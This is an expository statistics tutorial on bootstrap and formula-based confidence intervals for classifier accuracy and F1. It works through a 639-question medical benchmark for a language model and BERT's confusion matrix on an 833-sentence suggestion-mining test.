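# Bootstrap confidence intervals for classifier accuracy and F1 on benchmark tests, and what their width says about task difficulty

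## Test scores as estimates: accuracy, F1 and confidence intervals

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled examples on which researchers score a model. For a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, the usual scores are accuracy, the share of examples it labels correctly, and F1, which measures how well it finds the examples of one category. Because the benchmark is finite, another set of similar examples would produce slightly different scores. A confidence interval is a range around the score that expresses this variation. Researchers often compute it with the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets at random from the original and rescores the model on each.

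These intervals differ a great deal in width. A model might score 0.90 ± 0.01 on one benchmark and 0.60 ± 0.08 on another. Whether the wider interval means that the second task is harder, or marks a realistic limit on what anyone can report there, depends on what determines the width. To explain that, we first treat the test set as a sample.

### The population behind a test set

Each labelled example in a benchmark is a test item, and n is the number of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of an evaluation as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The true score is the accuracy or F1 the model would get on that whole population. Nobody can observe the true score, so the benchmark score serves as an estimate of it. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, make the same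 assumption about hospital images. The population is easier to picture there, because the model will be used on patients beyond those in the test set.

People who quote a score do not always have the population in mind. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answers, its benchmark accuracy is known exactly, but its generalized accuracy is still uncertain because of the choice of questions. NIST therefore finds wider intervals for generalized accuracy. Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For accuracy, the true score is generalized accuracy.

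The random draw is an idealisation. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling to choose at least some of their items, and 7.0% used only random sampling. They give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on those questions does not predict performance on larger numbers. An interval around the score is still meaningful, but only for problems with similarly easy arithmetic.

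### From four counts to F1

Take a classifier that flags complaints among customer emails. The test set holds 200 emails, and human readers have marked 40 of them as complaints. Complaints are the positive class here, and their share of the test items, 20%, is the prevalence. A confusion matrix sets the human labels against the classifier's:

| | Classifier: complaint | Classifier: other |
|---|---|---|
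| Human: complaint | 30 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| Human: other | 15 false positives (FP) | 145 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is (TP + TN) / n, or 175/200 = 87.5%. Precision is the share of flagged emails that really are complaints, TP / (TP + FP) = 30/45 = 66.7%. Recall is the share of real complaints that the classifier flags, TP / (TP + FN) = 30/40 = 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to

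F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 60/85 = 0.706.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A classifier with perfect precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 0.55.

F1 is used because accuracy can make a poor classifier look good. A program that never flags anything gets 80% accuracy on these emails but an F1 of zero. For this reason, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calls accuracy inappropriate when the categories are unequal in size. F1 also has a limitation, since the same value can come from high precision with low recall or the reverse.

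The F1 formula does not include true negatives. F1 depends only on the relevant items, those that are positive or that the classifier predicted to be positive. Their number, TP + FP + FN, is written as ν and is 55 here. If the company added a thousand easy emails to the 200-item test, none of them complaints and all classified correctly, accuracy would rise to 97.9%, but F1 would stay at 0.706 because it would still depend on the same 55 items.

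With several classes, or when both of two classes matter, researchers often report macro-F1, the unweighted mean of the per-class F1 scores. This gives small classes the same weight as large ones. If "other" is the positive class, F1 is 290/315 = 0.921, so macro-F1 is 0.813. Micro-averaging instead computes F1 from the counts pooled over all classes. When every item has exactly one label and one prediction, micro-F1 equals accuracy, here 0.875.

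### Standard error

Suppose the company collects more batches of 200 emails from the same stream and scores the same classifier on each. The accuracy might be 87.5% on one batch, 85% on the next and 90% on the third. The standard deviation of the score over such repeated samples of equal size is its standard error. For accuracy, a single sample is enough to estimate the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of emails. Here that is √(0.875 × 0.125/200) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. Because of the square root, using four times as many emails (800) would only halve the standard error, to 1.2 points.

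Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses beneath every score, as researchers in other sciences do. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, or from about 83% to 92% for the email classifier.

### What the 95% refers to

Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in 1934 and worked out their theory in 1937. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) defines a 95% interval as one produced by a procedure that, in repeated sampling, has a 95% probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. The 95% is a property of the procedure. If a thousand teams each drew their own 200 emails and applied a sound procedure, about 950 of their intervals would contain the true accuracy, but no team could tell from its own data whether its interval did.

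The 95% describes how often the procedure produces intervals that contain the true accuracy, but it is commonly misread as the chance that the true accuracy lies between 83% and 92%. Morey and colleagues call this misreading the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and quote Neyman on whether the probability still applies once a sample has been drawn: "The answer is obviously in the negative." They illustrate the point with a deliberately silly procedure that draws two observations from a continuous population. If the first is larger than the second, it reports an interval containing every number; otherwise it reports an empty one. Half of these intervals contain the true mean, so this is a valid 50% procedure, but anyone who sees a particular interval knows whether it contains the mean.

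For an accuracy on a few hundred items, misreading a 95% interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true value seldom changes the numbers much. Calculating that chance requires a prior distribution, an assumption about which values were plausible before the data came in. With a flat prior, the ends of the Bayesian interval for the email classifier are within about a percentage point of those above. The misreading does harm when other evidence exists. If the same classifier had scored 80% on 20,000 earlier emails from the same stream, the interval from 83% to 92% would almost certainly miss the true value, but it would still be labelled 95%. The label also depends on the assumptions behind the interval. The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the 95% describes how often such intervals contain the true value over very many studies when all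 those assumptions are correct.

Researchers misinterpret confidence intervals about as readily as students do. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every group, including people with substantial statistical training. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) describe a 2014 survey in which researchers endorsed, on average, more than three of six false statements about confidence intervals. Critics have argued that some of the six could be defended as correct, so the exact count is open to dispute.

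### Coverage and width

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true score, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Simulations can measure coverage because the experimenter sets the true score in advance. An interval's width is the distance between its ends, and its half-width is the "±" figure. A good method produces narrow intervals with the right coverage. An interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true score but is useless. A narrow interval with poor coverage is worse, because it can lead readers to trust a wrong number.

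According to André and colleagues, the width of a confidence interval grows with the variability of the results from item to item and shrinks with the size of the test, typically in proportion to 1/√n. They add that the width also depends on the method, because some methods produce intervals wider than they need to be, with coverage above 95%. A wide interval can therefore reflect either an imprecise estimate or a cautious method.

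Morey and colleagues argue that an interval's width need not reflect its precision. In their example, a professor and a student each analyse a random half of the same 50 participants. The student's interval is 52 ± 2 and the professor's is 53 ± 4. The student wants to give the narrower result more weight, but weighting them equally gives 52.5, the mean of all 50 participants. The widths differ only because one half happened to vary more than the other. This problem affects accuracy less, because its estimated standard error depends only on the observed score and n, so two halves of a test with nearly equal scores have intervals of nearly equal width. Even so, the width of an accuracy interval contains no information beyond those two quantities.

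### The bootstrap

The formula for the standard error of accuracy works because accuracy is a simple share of items. F1 is not a simple share, because the number of relevant items in its denominator also changes when the company draws a new sample of emails. Anglin considers the bootstrap particularly compelling for F1 for this reason. Miller considers it unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, where the formula is already sound.

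Drawing thousands of fresh test sets from the population would show how much the score varies, but the population is out of reach and labels cost money. In 1979 the statistician Bradley Efron proposed treating the sample as if it were the population. The computer draws n items from the n test items with replacement, so some items appear two or three times and others not at all, then computes the score on this resample. It repeats this B times. The standard deviation of the B scores estimates the standard error, and the range between their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles is the percentile bootstrap interval, which Efron described in 1981. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives an example in which a student timed the commercials in ten half-hours of television. The average was 9.21 minutes, and the middle 95% of 10,000 resampled averages ran from 8.38 to 9.99.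 Hesterberg cautions that percentile intervals are too short in samples this small.

Bootstrap resampling adds no new information to the sample. The resampled scores centre on the observed score, whatever the true score is, and they cannot reflect kinds of items that the sample lacks. If a classifier gets all 50 items of a small test right, every resample is also perfect and the percentile interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though a classifier with a true accuracy of 97% gets all 50 right about one time in five.

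### A fixed model or a retrained one

Tutorials also use the word "bootstrap" for a procedure that retrains the model. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, describes drawing a resample of the dataset, fitting a new model to it, computing that model's accuracy, and repeating. In the version Raschka prefers, each model is tested on the examples its own resample left out. Percentiles of these accuracies then give the interval, as they do when one resamples test items, so the two kinds of interval look alike when reported.

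When the bootstrap is applied to a fixed model, the classifier labels each test item once and the computer resamples the stored results, so the interval concerns this one model's score on the population. When the model is retrained on each resample, the spread of scores also includes differences between models that learned from different data. A resample contains on average only about 63.2% of the distinct examples, so each retrained model learns from fewer distinct examples than the final one will, which tends to lower its accuracy. André and colleagues treat the uncertainty of a trained model and that of a whole learning procedure, with its training sets, random seeds and settings, as distinct problems that both matter. A hospital about to install a finished model needs the fixed-model interval, as does anyone testing a large language model on a benchmark, who can hardly retrain it a thousand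 times. The quickest way to tell which procedure produced a published interval is to look for a training step inside the resampling loop.

### How often benchmark papers report uncertainty

Few benchmark papers give an interval of either kind. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) writes that only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers "report any statistics". The figure comes from a review by Bean and colleagues, who started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword filter reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers settled on the final 445. Of these, 16.0%, or about 71 papers, "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results".

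That is narrower than reporting "any statistics", and it combines intervals with significance tests, so the share of papers that put an interval around each score is unknown. The figure is also somewhat uncertain, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 over all the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it stops at 2024. Its figure is still the best rough estimate available for academic papers up to that year, and there is no sign that a stricter count would be higher.

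Reporting of uncertainty looks somewhat better in psychology, but in an informal search of that literature, Anglin found that fewer than half of the articles that used language models and reported precision, recall or F1 gave any measure of uncertainty. André and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies that submit AI-enabled medical devices for approval.

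## An accuracy interval worked by hand: 639 medical questions

When a patient's condition falls outside the standard guidelines, physicians sometimes search for published reports of similar cases. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, turned such reports into OGCaReBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models can recommend the next step for such patients. Without retrieving any documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 56.0% of the questions correctly, the best result among nine models. The team reported a 95% percentile bootstrap interval of 52.27% to 59.94%. Accuracy is simple enough that a reader can reproduce this interval with a pocket calculator.

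### The test

Lee and colleagues collected 53,617 open-access case reports and kept the 28,219 that were recent and rarely cited, reasoning that guidelines may already reflect much-cited cases. They drew 1,500 of these at random. GPT-5.2 extracted a question and a reference answer from each suitable report, and a second model, Claude Opus 4, changed details such as the patient's age so that the question no longer matched the original case. Eight physicians then rated the pairs from 1 to 5. The test consists of the 639 pairs rated 4 or 5.

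Models answer in free text, and GPT-5.2, which is also one of the models tested, labels each answer "equivalent" to the reference (scored 1) or a "mismatch" (scored 0). In one case the reference answer is a partial jejunectomy, which removes part of the small intestine. A model that recommended "conversion surgery" scored 0 because it had the right category of treatment but did not name the operation. GPT-5.2 scored 358 ones and 281 zeros, for an accuracy of 358/639, or 56.03%.

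The random draw makes the population behind this benchmark easier to describe than most. It is the set of questions the same procedure would produce from all 28,219 reports, perhaps 12,000 questions if the yield stayed the same. GPT-5.2's true score is its accuracy on that full set.

### The percentile bootstrap, step by step

The computer needs only the 639 stored marks. It never puts a question to the model again.

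```
marks = 639 values, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

repeat B = 1000 times:
    resample = 639 values drawn from marks, with replacement
    record sum(resample) / 639

sort the 1000 recorded accuracies from lowest to highest
lower end = the 25th value    (2.5th percentile)
upper end = the 975th value   (97.5th percentile)
```

One resample might contain 351 correct answers (54.9%) and the next 367 (57.4%). After a thousand rounds, the accuracies form a bell-shaped distribution around 56%. Anglin describes the same rule of taking the 25th and 975th of 1,000 sorted values. Some software interpolates between neighbouring values instead, which rarely makes a visible difference on a test of this size.

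Each resample has to be the same size as the test. Drawing only 300 marks each time would measure how much accuracy varies on 300-question tests, which would make the interval too wide. André and colleagues define the percentile interval for any summary statistic, so changing the program's scoring line to compute F1 gives an interval for F1.

The published ends of the interval look more precise than they are. A resample contains a whole number of correct answers, so its accuracy can only change in steps of 1/639, or 0.16 percentage points. The lower end, 52.27%, is 334/639, and the upper end, 59.94%, is 383/639. The interval runs from 24 fewer correct answers than GPT-5.2 gave to 25 more.

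### Replacing the simulation with the binomial distribution

Each draw picks one of 639 marks, of which 358 are ones. Because the computer puts the mark back before drawing again, the chance of a one is 358/639 every time, whatever came before. Counting the ones in a resample is therefore like counting heads in 639 tosses of a coin that lands heads 56.03% of the time. Such a count follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k correct answers is

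P(k) = C(639, k) × (358/639)^k × (281/639)^(639 − k),

where C(639, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 639. The standard deviation of the count is

√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(639 × 0.5603 × 0.4397) = 12.55 questions.

Dividing by 639 gives a bootstrap standard error of 1.96 percentage points, exactly the value given by the standard error formula for accuracy, which takes fewer steps.

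Hesterberg notes that data consisting of ones and zeros have comparatively few distinct resamples, so one can sometimes calculate the whole bootstrap distribution instead of sampling from it. Here the number of correct answers can take only 640 values, from 0 to 639. Adding up the binomial probabilities puts the exact 2.5th percentile at 333 questions and the 97.5th at 383. The published lower end is one question higher because the team used 1,000 random resamples. About 2.6% of all possible resamples contain 333 correct answers or fewer. A random set of 1,000 would include about 26 of these, give or take five, so the 25th-lowest value is nearly as likely to be 334 as 333. More resamples would reduce this Monte Carlo error but would not systematically narrow the interval, because the number of resamples, B, does not appear in the formula for the spread.

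### The normal formula and the Wilson interval

With this many questions the binomial distribution is almost indistinguishable from a normal, bell-shaped curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. This is why an interval can simply extend 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. Statisticians call the result the normal or Wald interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

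For GPT-5.2 the square root is 1.96 points (its match with the multiplier is a coincidence), so the interval is 56.03% ± 3.85 points, or 52.18% to 59.87%. Lee and colleagues published bootstrap intervals for four models, each with and without retrieved documents. The normal formula comes within about a quarter of a percentage point, or less than two questions, of all sixteen interval ends.

The formula's weakness is that it calculates the standard error as though the observed accuracy were the true one. Near 56% this hardly matters, because p(1 − p) changes very little there, but close to 0% or 100% it changes fast. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that on a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, some of the intervals extend past 100% and others shrink to a single point. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal curve.) The paper also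 shows that an interval extends outside the possible range whenever the accuracy or the error rate is below 1/(1 + n/1.96²). On 20 questions, the interval extends past 100% for any model with 17 to 19 correct answers. On 639 questions, that takes an accuracy above 99.4%.

The interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 avoids the problem by calculating the standard error separately for each candidate value. It contains every possible true accuracy q for which the observed score lies within 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n) of q. Solving that condition for q gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

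The 95% Wilson score interval for an observed accuracy p on n questions is ( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

For GPT-5.2, the Wilson interval runs from 52.15% to 59.83%. Anglin interprets the midpoint as the accuracy the model would have if the test contained about four extra questions, half of them right and half wrong, which here gives (358 + 1.92)/(639 + 3.84) = 55.99%. Four extra questions make little difference to a test of 639, but on a small test they pull the interval noticeably towards 50%. Anglin calculates both the normal and Wilson intervals for a classifier that finds 88% of the positive items. With 300 positive items, the normal interval runs from 0.843 to 0.917 and the Wilson interval from 0.838 to 0.912. With 30, they run from 0.763 to 0.996 and from 0.719 to 0.955. For a perfect score on 50 items, the percentile bootstrap and the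 normal formula both give a single point, while the Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100%.

On the medical questions, every method gives practically the same answer:

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap, 1,000 resamples (published) | 52.27% | 59.94% |
| Exact binomial percentiles | 52.11% | 59.94% |
| Normal formula | 52.18% | 59.87% |
| Wilson interval | 52.15% | 59.83% |

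The largest gap between any two rows is a single question, so the simulation wasn't needed here. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval for accuracy. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, likewise assign the Wilson interval to accuracy and the percentile bootstrap to F1 and other composite scores. Evaluation software often includes both. Mitra (2026), in *Spark-LLM-Eval*, describes a tool for very large tests that offers the percentile bootstrap with 1,000 resamples, the BCa interval and, for proportions such as accuracy, the Wilson interval, and notes that formulas are faster than resampling. The bootstrap's practical advantage is that one routine handles every metric.

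According to Baygin and colleagues, the shortcut requires independent cases and a fixed denominator. Accuracy is always calculated over the same 639 questions, but F1 has no fixed denominator, so no single binomial distribution describes F1. The shortcut also requires every answer to be marked 0 or 1. Miller criticises the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models for applying √(p(1 − p)/n) to scores that allow partial credit. Partial marks vary less than all-or-nothing marks with the same average, so intervals calculated this way tend to be too wide. For such scores, the standard error is the standard deviation of the individual marks divided by √n.

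### How the width shrinks as the test grows

The half-width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. If GPT-5.2 kept its 56% accuracy on longer tests of the same kind, its half-width would fall only from ±3.85 points on 639 questions to ±2.2 on 2,000 and ±1.4 on 5,000. Halving it to ±1.9 would take 2,556 questions, four times as many. Lee and colleagues got 639 usable questions out of 1,500 case reports, so they would have to put about 6,000 reports through the same process, with physicians rating the results, to get that many.

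Turned around, the formula gives the number of items for any half-width h that a benchmark's designers want:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h².

A margin of ±1 point at 56% accuracy requires about 9,500 questions. The bootstrap can also estimate how precise a larger study would be, and Hesterberg suggests doing this by drawing resamples larger than the original sample. Drawing 2,556 marks at a time from the 639 would give a half-width of about 1.9 points, but Hesterberg warns against presenting such an interval as the real one, since it overstates the precision of the data.

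The same rule works against anyone who divides a benchmark into categories. Lee and colleagues also report GPT-5.2's accuracy in each of eleven specialties. The table shows four of them, with Wilson intervals calculated from the numbers of correct answers:

| Specialty | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 284 | 161 | 56.7% | 50.9% to 62.3% |
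| Surgery | 169 | 90 | 53.3% | 45.7% to 60.6% |
| Neurology | 17 | 4 | 23.5% | 9.6% to 47.3% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 11 | 8 | 72.7% | 43.4% to 90.3% |

The specialties differ so much in size that the width of their intervals depends mainly on the number of questions, though accuracy has some influence. GPT-5.2 did worst in neurology and best in obstetrics and gynaecology, and both intervals are wide because both specialties have few questions. The interval is 38 points wide for neurology and 47 for obstetrics and gynaecology, so a wide interval here does not show that a specialty was hard for the model.

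Small categories are common. Bowyer and colleagues mention FrontierMath, which has about 300 research-level mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. They also mention LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark that averaged 55 examples per task at the time. At 56% accuracy, 55 examples give an interval of about ±13 points.

### Which score to print, and what to print with it

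Lee and colleagues list both GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original questions, 56.0%, and the mean of its 1,000 resampled accuracies, 55.97%. The first is the better figure to report, because resamples centre on the observed score and their mean is that score plus random noise. With a standard error of 1.96 points, that noise is typically about 1.96/√1000, or 0.06 points, which is enough to explain the difference here.

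For the same reason, the match between the two figures is not evidence about the benchmark. They would agree almost as closely on a test of 20 questions, where the interval would be more than 40 points wide. Lee and colleagues nevertheless take the match as confirmation that their test gives a stable estimate and that 639 questions are "sufficient for model comparison". Whether 639 questions are enough depends on the gap between the models. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored 37.1%, and its interval ends at 41.00%, far below the start of GPT-5.2's. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 51.8%, and its interval, 47.73% to 55.71%, overlaps GPT-5.2's. The overlap does not settle which model is better, because both answered the same questions and a proper comparison has to account for that.

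An interval is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces in its appendix the author checklist of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. NeurIPS asks authors to explain how they calculated their error bars, name the source of variation the bars capture, and make clear whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. For a bootstrap interval around a benchmark score, that means stating the number of items n, the number of resamples B, the type of interval and the unit resampled.

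*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how reliably language models perform when the prompt changes, gives nearly all of this in one short appendix. It specifies 95% percentile intervals, 1,000 resamples, a random seed of 42, and the resampling unit for each metric. For most metrics the unit is a single test example, but for one it is a combination of model and dataset, of which there are 25 for each version of the prompt. That metric's interval depends on how much the 25 combinations differ from one another, so a reader who assumed that examples were resampled would misjudge what it measures. The appendix also uses "n=1000" for the number of resamples, which a reader could mistake for the number of test items.

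A paper also needs to name the exact variant of the interval it reports. To check GPT-5.2's marking, physicians reviewed 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 93. Lee and colleagues give a Wilson interval of 85.6% to 96.9% for that agreement rate, but the formula above gives 86.3% to 96.6%. Their figures match a variant with a continuity correction, a small adjustment for counts being whole numbers. The difference is harmless here, but someone who tried to reproduce the published interval with the standard formula would think one of the two was wrong.

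GPT-5.2 answered 358 of 639 questions correctly, an accuracy of 56.0% (95% percentile bootstrap interval 52.3% to 59.9%, from 1,000 resamples of individual questions). One decimal place is enough because each question is worth 0.16 percentage points. Reporting the raw count lets readers check this interval or calculate a different one without access to the data.

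## An F1 interval with few positives: finding suggestions in 833 forum posts

Users of software companies' feedback forums mix requests for new features with bug reports, complaints and thanks. Negi, Daudert and Buitelaar (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 9*, describe a competition in which 33 teams built classifiers to pick out suggestions from such text. For one half of the competition, the organisers scraped posts from a forum for Windows developers and another for the news-reading app Feedly, then split the posts into sentences. The test set has 833 of these sentences, and human annotators marked 87 (10.4%) as suggestions.

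Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on this task. BERT is old, but they published all four counts of its confusion matrix, so readers can check every figure below.

| | BERT: suggestion | BERT: other |
|---|---|---|
| Human: suggestion | 77 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Human: other | 44 false positives | 702 true negatives |

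BERT labelled 779 of the 833 sentences correctly, an accuracy of 93.5%, and the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of ±1.7 points. Its recall is 77/87, or 88.5%, and its precision is 77/121, or 63.6%, so its F1 is 154/208 = 0.740. An earlier team scored 0.731 with the same model on the same test. Lam and colleagues calculated the 95% interval for F1 in four ways, and the widths ranged from 0.133 to 0.139, or roughly ±7 points.

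The F1 interval is about four times as wide as the accuracy interval. Both are computed from the same answers to the same sentences, so task difficulty cannot explain the difference in width.

### Why only 131 sentences count

Most of BERT's accuracy comes from the 702 sentences it correctly classified as non-suggestions. These do not count towards F1, so its effective sample is only the remaining ν = 77 + 44 + 10 = 131 sentences.

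F1 is not a proportion, but it is a simple function of one. Let F* be the share of relevant items that are true positives, TP/ν, which is 77/131 = 0.588 here. (Statisticians also know it as the Jaccard coefficient.) The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals TP + ν. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by ν gives

F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*).

For BERT this is 1.176/1.588 = 0.740, as before. F1 always rises when F* rises, and each relevant sentence is either a true positive or an error, so the binomial reasoning that works for accuracy works for F* too. Lam and colleagues use this to set out the variance of F1, following an earlier derivation by Flores and colleagues:

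1. Among ν relevant items, the number of true positives follows a binomial distribution, so Var(F*) = F*(1 − F*)/ν. For BERT, the standard error of F* is √(0.588 × 0.412/131) = 0.043.
2. The slope of F1 against F* is 2/(1 + F*)². At F* = 0.588 it is 0.79, so an increase of one point in F* raises F1 by about 0.8 of a point.
3. For small changes, the variance of F1 is the variance of F* times the square of the slope (statisticians call this the delta method). This gives Var(F1) = 4F*(1 − F*) / (ν(1 + F*)⁴).
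4. Solving the formula for F1 backwards gives F* = F1/(2 − F1). Hence 1 − F* = 2(1 − F1)/(2 − F1) and 1 + F* = 2/(2 − F1). Substituting these into the variance leaves

Var(F1) = F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)² / (2ν).

With F1 = 0.740 and ν = 131, the variance is 0.00116 and the standard error 0.034. Multiplying by 1.96 gives ±6.7 points.

Treating F1 as a proportion of all 833 sentences would give ±3.0 points, less than half the correct margin. F1 leaves out the true negatives, which makes its interval about four times as wide as the one for accuracy, for two reasons. The sample shrinks from 833 to 131, which widens the interval by a factor of √(833/131), or about 2.5. BERT is also right on only 59% of the remaining sentences, compared with 94% of the full test, so results vary more from item to item, which widens the interval by a further factor of about 1.6.

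The derivation treats ν as fixed, although another batch of 833 sentences might contain 115 relevant items or 145. Allowing for this variation raises the standard error by only about a third of one percent.

The gap also appears on much larger tests. In *Confidence Intervals for Evaluation of Data Mining*, Yuan and Jiang (2025) scored three classifiers on 10,000 items by accuracy and by F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had an accuracy of 0.926, with an interval from 0.919 to 0.932. Its F0.5 was 0.274, and the interval, from 0.219 to 0.329, was about eight times as wide. These intervals are somewhat wider than ordinary ones because all six have to hold at once. Logistic regression had the highest accuracy, at 0.935, and by far the lowest F0.5, at 0.090.

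Lam and colleagues give these intervals for BERT:

| Method | 95% interval for F1 | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.665 to 0.805 | 0.139 |
| Wald | 0.674 to 0.807 | 0.134 |
| Wilson direct | 0.664 to 0.799 | 0.135 |
| Wilson indirect | 0.669 to 0.801 | 0.133 |

The Wald interval uses the standard error just derived. The Clopper-Pearson method computes an interval for F* from exact binomial probabilities, which makes it conservative and a little wide, and then converts both ends to F1. The indirect Wilson method converts a Wilson interval for F* in the same way. For BERT, the Wilson interval for F* is 0.502 to 0.668, and F1 = 2F*/(1 + F*), so the interval for F1 is 0.669 to 0.801. The direct Wilson method recalculates the standard error for every candidate value of F1, which leads to a fourth-degree equation. Lam and colleagues proved that this equation has exactly two solutions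 between 0 and 1 whenever the test has at least three relevant items. They recommend the two Wilson methods, partly because the Wald interval misses the true F1 too often on small tests.

### The percentile bootstrap for F1

The bootstrap doesn't require this algebra, but it must resample each test item's human label and predicted label as a pair. Resampling the two columns separately would match the human label for one sentence with BERT's prediction for another, and the F1 scores would centre on about 0.12.

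The rest works as it did for the medical questions, except that the computer records 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) for each resample. One resample might contain 81 true positives, 39 false positives and 9 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.771. Another might contain 70, 50 and 13, for an F1 of 0.690. The middle 95% of the scores runs from about 0.67 to 0.80, which almost exactly matches the interval from the formulas.

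A program can get the same result faster by drawing the four totals of the confusion matrix directly, without resampling the items. Each bootstrap draw picks a true positive with probability 77/833, a false positive with probability 44/833, a false negative with probability 10/833 and a true negative with probability 702/833. The totals after 833 draws therefore follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. Drawing the totals from this distribution is exact, because any given set of totals is equally likely under both procedures. Anyone can therefore compute a bootstrap interval from a published confusion matrix. The four counts are not enough, however, if the program draws whole posts or whole patients instead of one item at a time.

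The approximate formula above is short, though an exact formula for the uncertainty in F1 would be unwieldy. Researchers often choose the bootstrap for F1 because they believe no formula exists. Zou, Guo and Xi (2026), in *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification*, a comparison of methods for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, give as one reason for using it that F1 "has no closed-form variance", and Anglin writes that F1 has no readily available formula for the standard error. In contrast, *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* uses 1,000 resamples for every metric except F1, for which it uses a delta-method formula. Either approach is adequate for a test like the forum sentences.

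### Resamples without positives

Recall is undefined for a resample with no positive items, because recall divides by the number of positives. With 87 suggestions among 833 sentences, such resamples almost never occur. But in Anglin's smallest simulated test, which has 30 items, about three of them positive, 0.9³⁰ or 4.2% of resamples contain no positives. That exceeds the 2.5% of scores that fall below a 95% interval, so the interval's lower end depends on how these resamples are handled.

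Software usually gives such resamples an F1 of zero. According to the documentation for *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*, in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, F1 is undefined only when there are no true positives, false positives or false negatives. The function then returns 0 with a warning, unless the user sets another value. If the resample has no positives but some false positives, F1 is 0. *RDMA* (2025), a study of mining health records for rare diseases, likewise sets precision, recall and F1 to zero whenever a denominator is zero. On the 30-item test, this rule would put the lower end of the interval at zero.

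Anglin instead leaves out resamples without positives when calculating the percentiles. This avoids an artificial zero, but the interval then describes only samples that contain a positive. A third remedy, also Anglin's, is to add one invented item to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix before resampling. The 30-item test then has 34 items, about five of them positive, and the share of empty resamples falls from 4.2% to about 0.5%. The invented items lower high scores slightly, much as the Wilson interval does for accuracy. Whichever rule researchers use, they should report the number of empty resamples next to the interval. If there are more than a handful, the test is too small for the percentile method.

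A test can be too small even if every resample contains a positive. In *Machine-Learning-Based Prediction of Preterm Birth in Women with Huge Uterine Fibroids*, one group of test patients contained only two women who gave birth early. The model identified both, so recall was 1.00 in every resample, and the researchers warn readers not to take this as evidence of stable performance. The F1 interval ran from 0.44 to 0.80, which are the scores of a model that finds both positives and raises five false alarms (4/9) or one (4/5). A test of seven women, with three false alarms among the five who gave birth at term, would reproduce the published mean F1 of 0.59, mean precision of 0.42 and mean accuracy of 0.57.

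### Stratified resampling and fixed class counts

Stratified resampling also avoids empty resamples, by holding the class counts fixed. Here it would draw 87 sentences from the 87 suggestions and 746 from the other 746, so every resample would have the same prevalence as the test. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report on filters that protect language models from attacks, stratifies more finely, resampling 10,000 times within each combination of data source and label so that rare groups "do not collapse".

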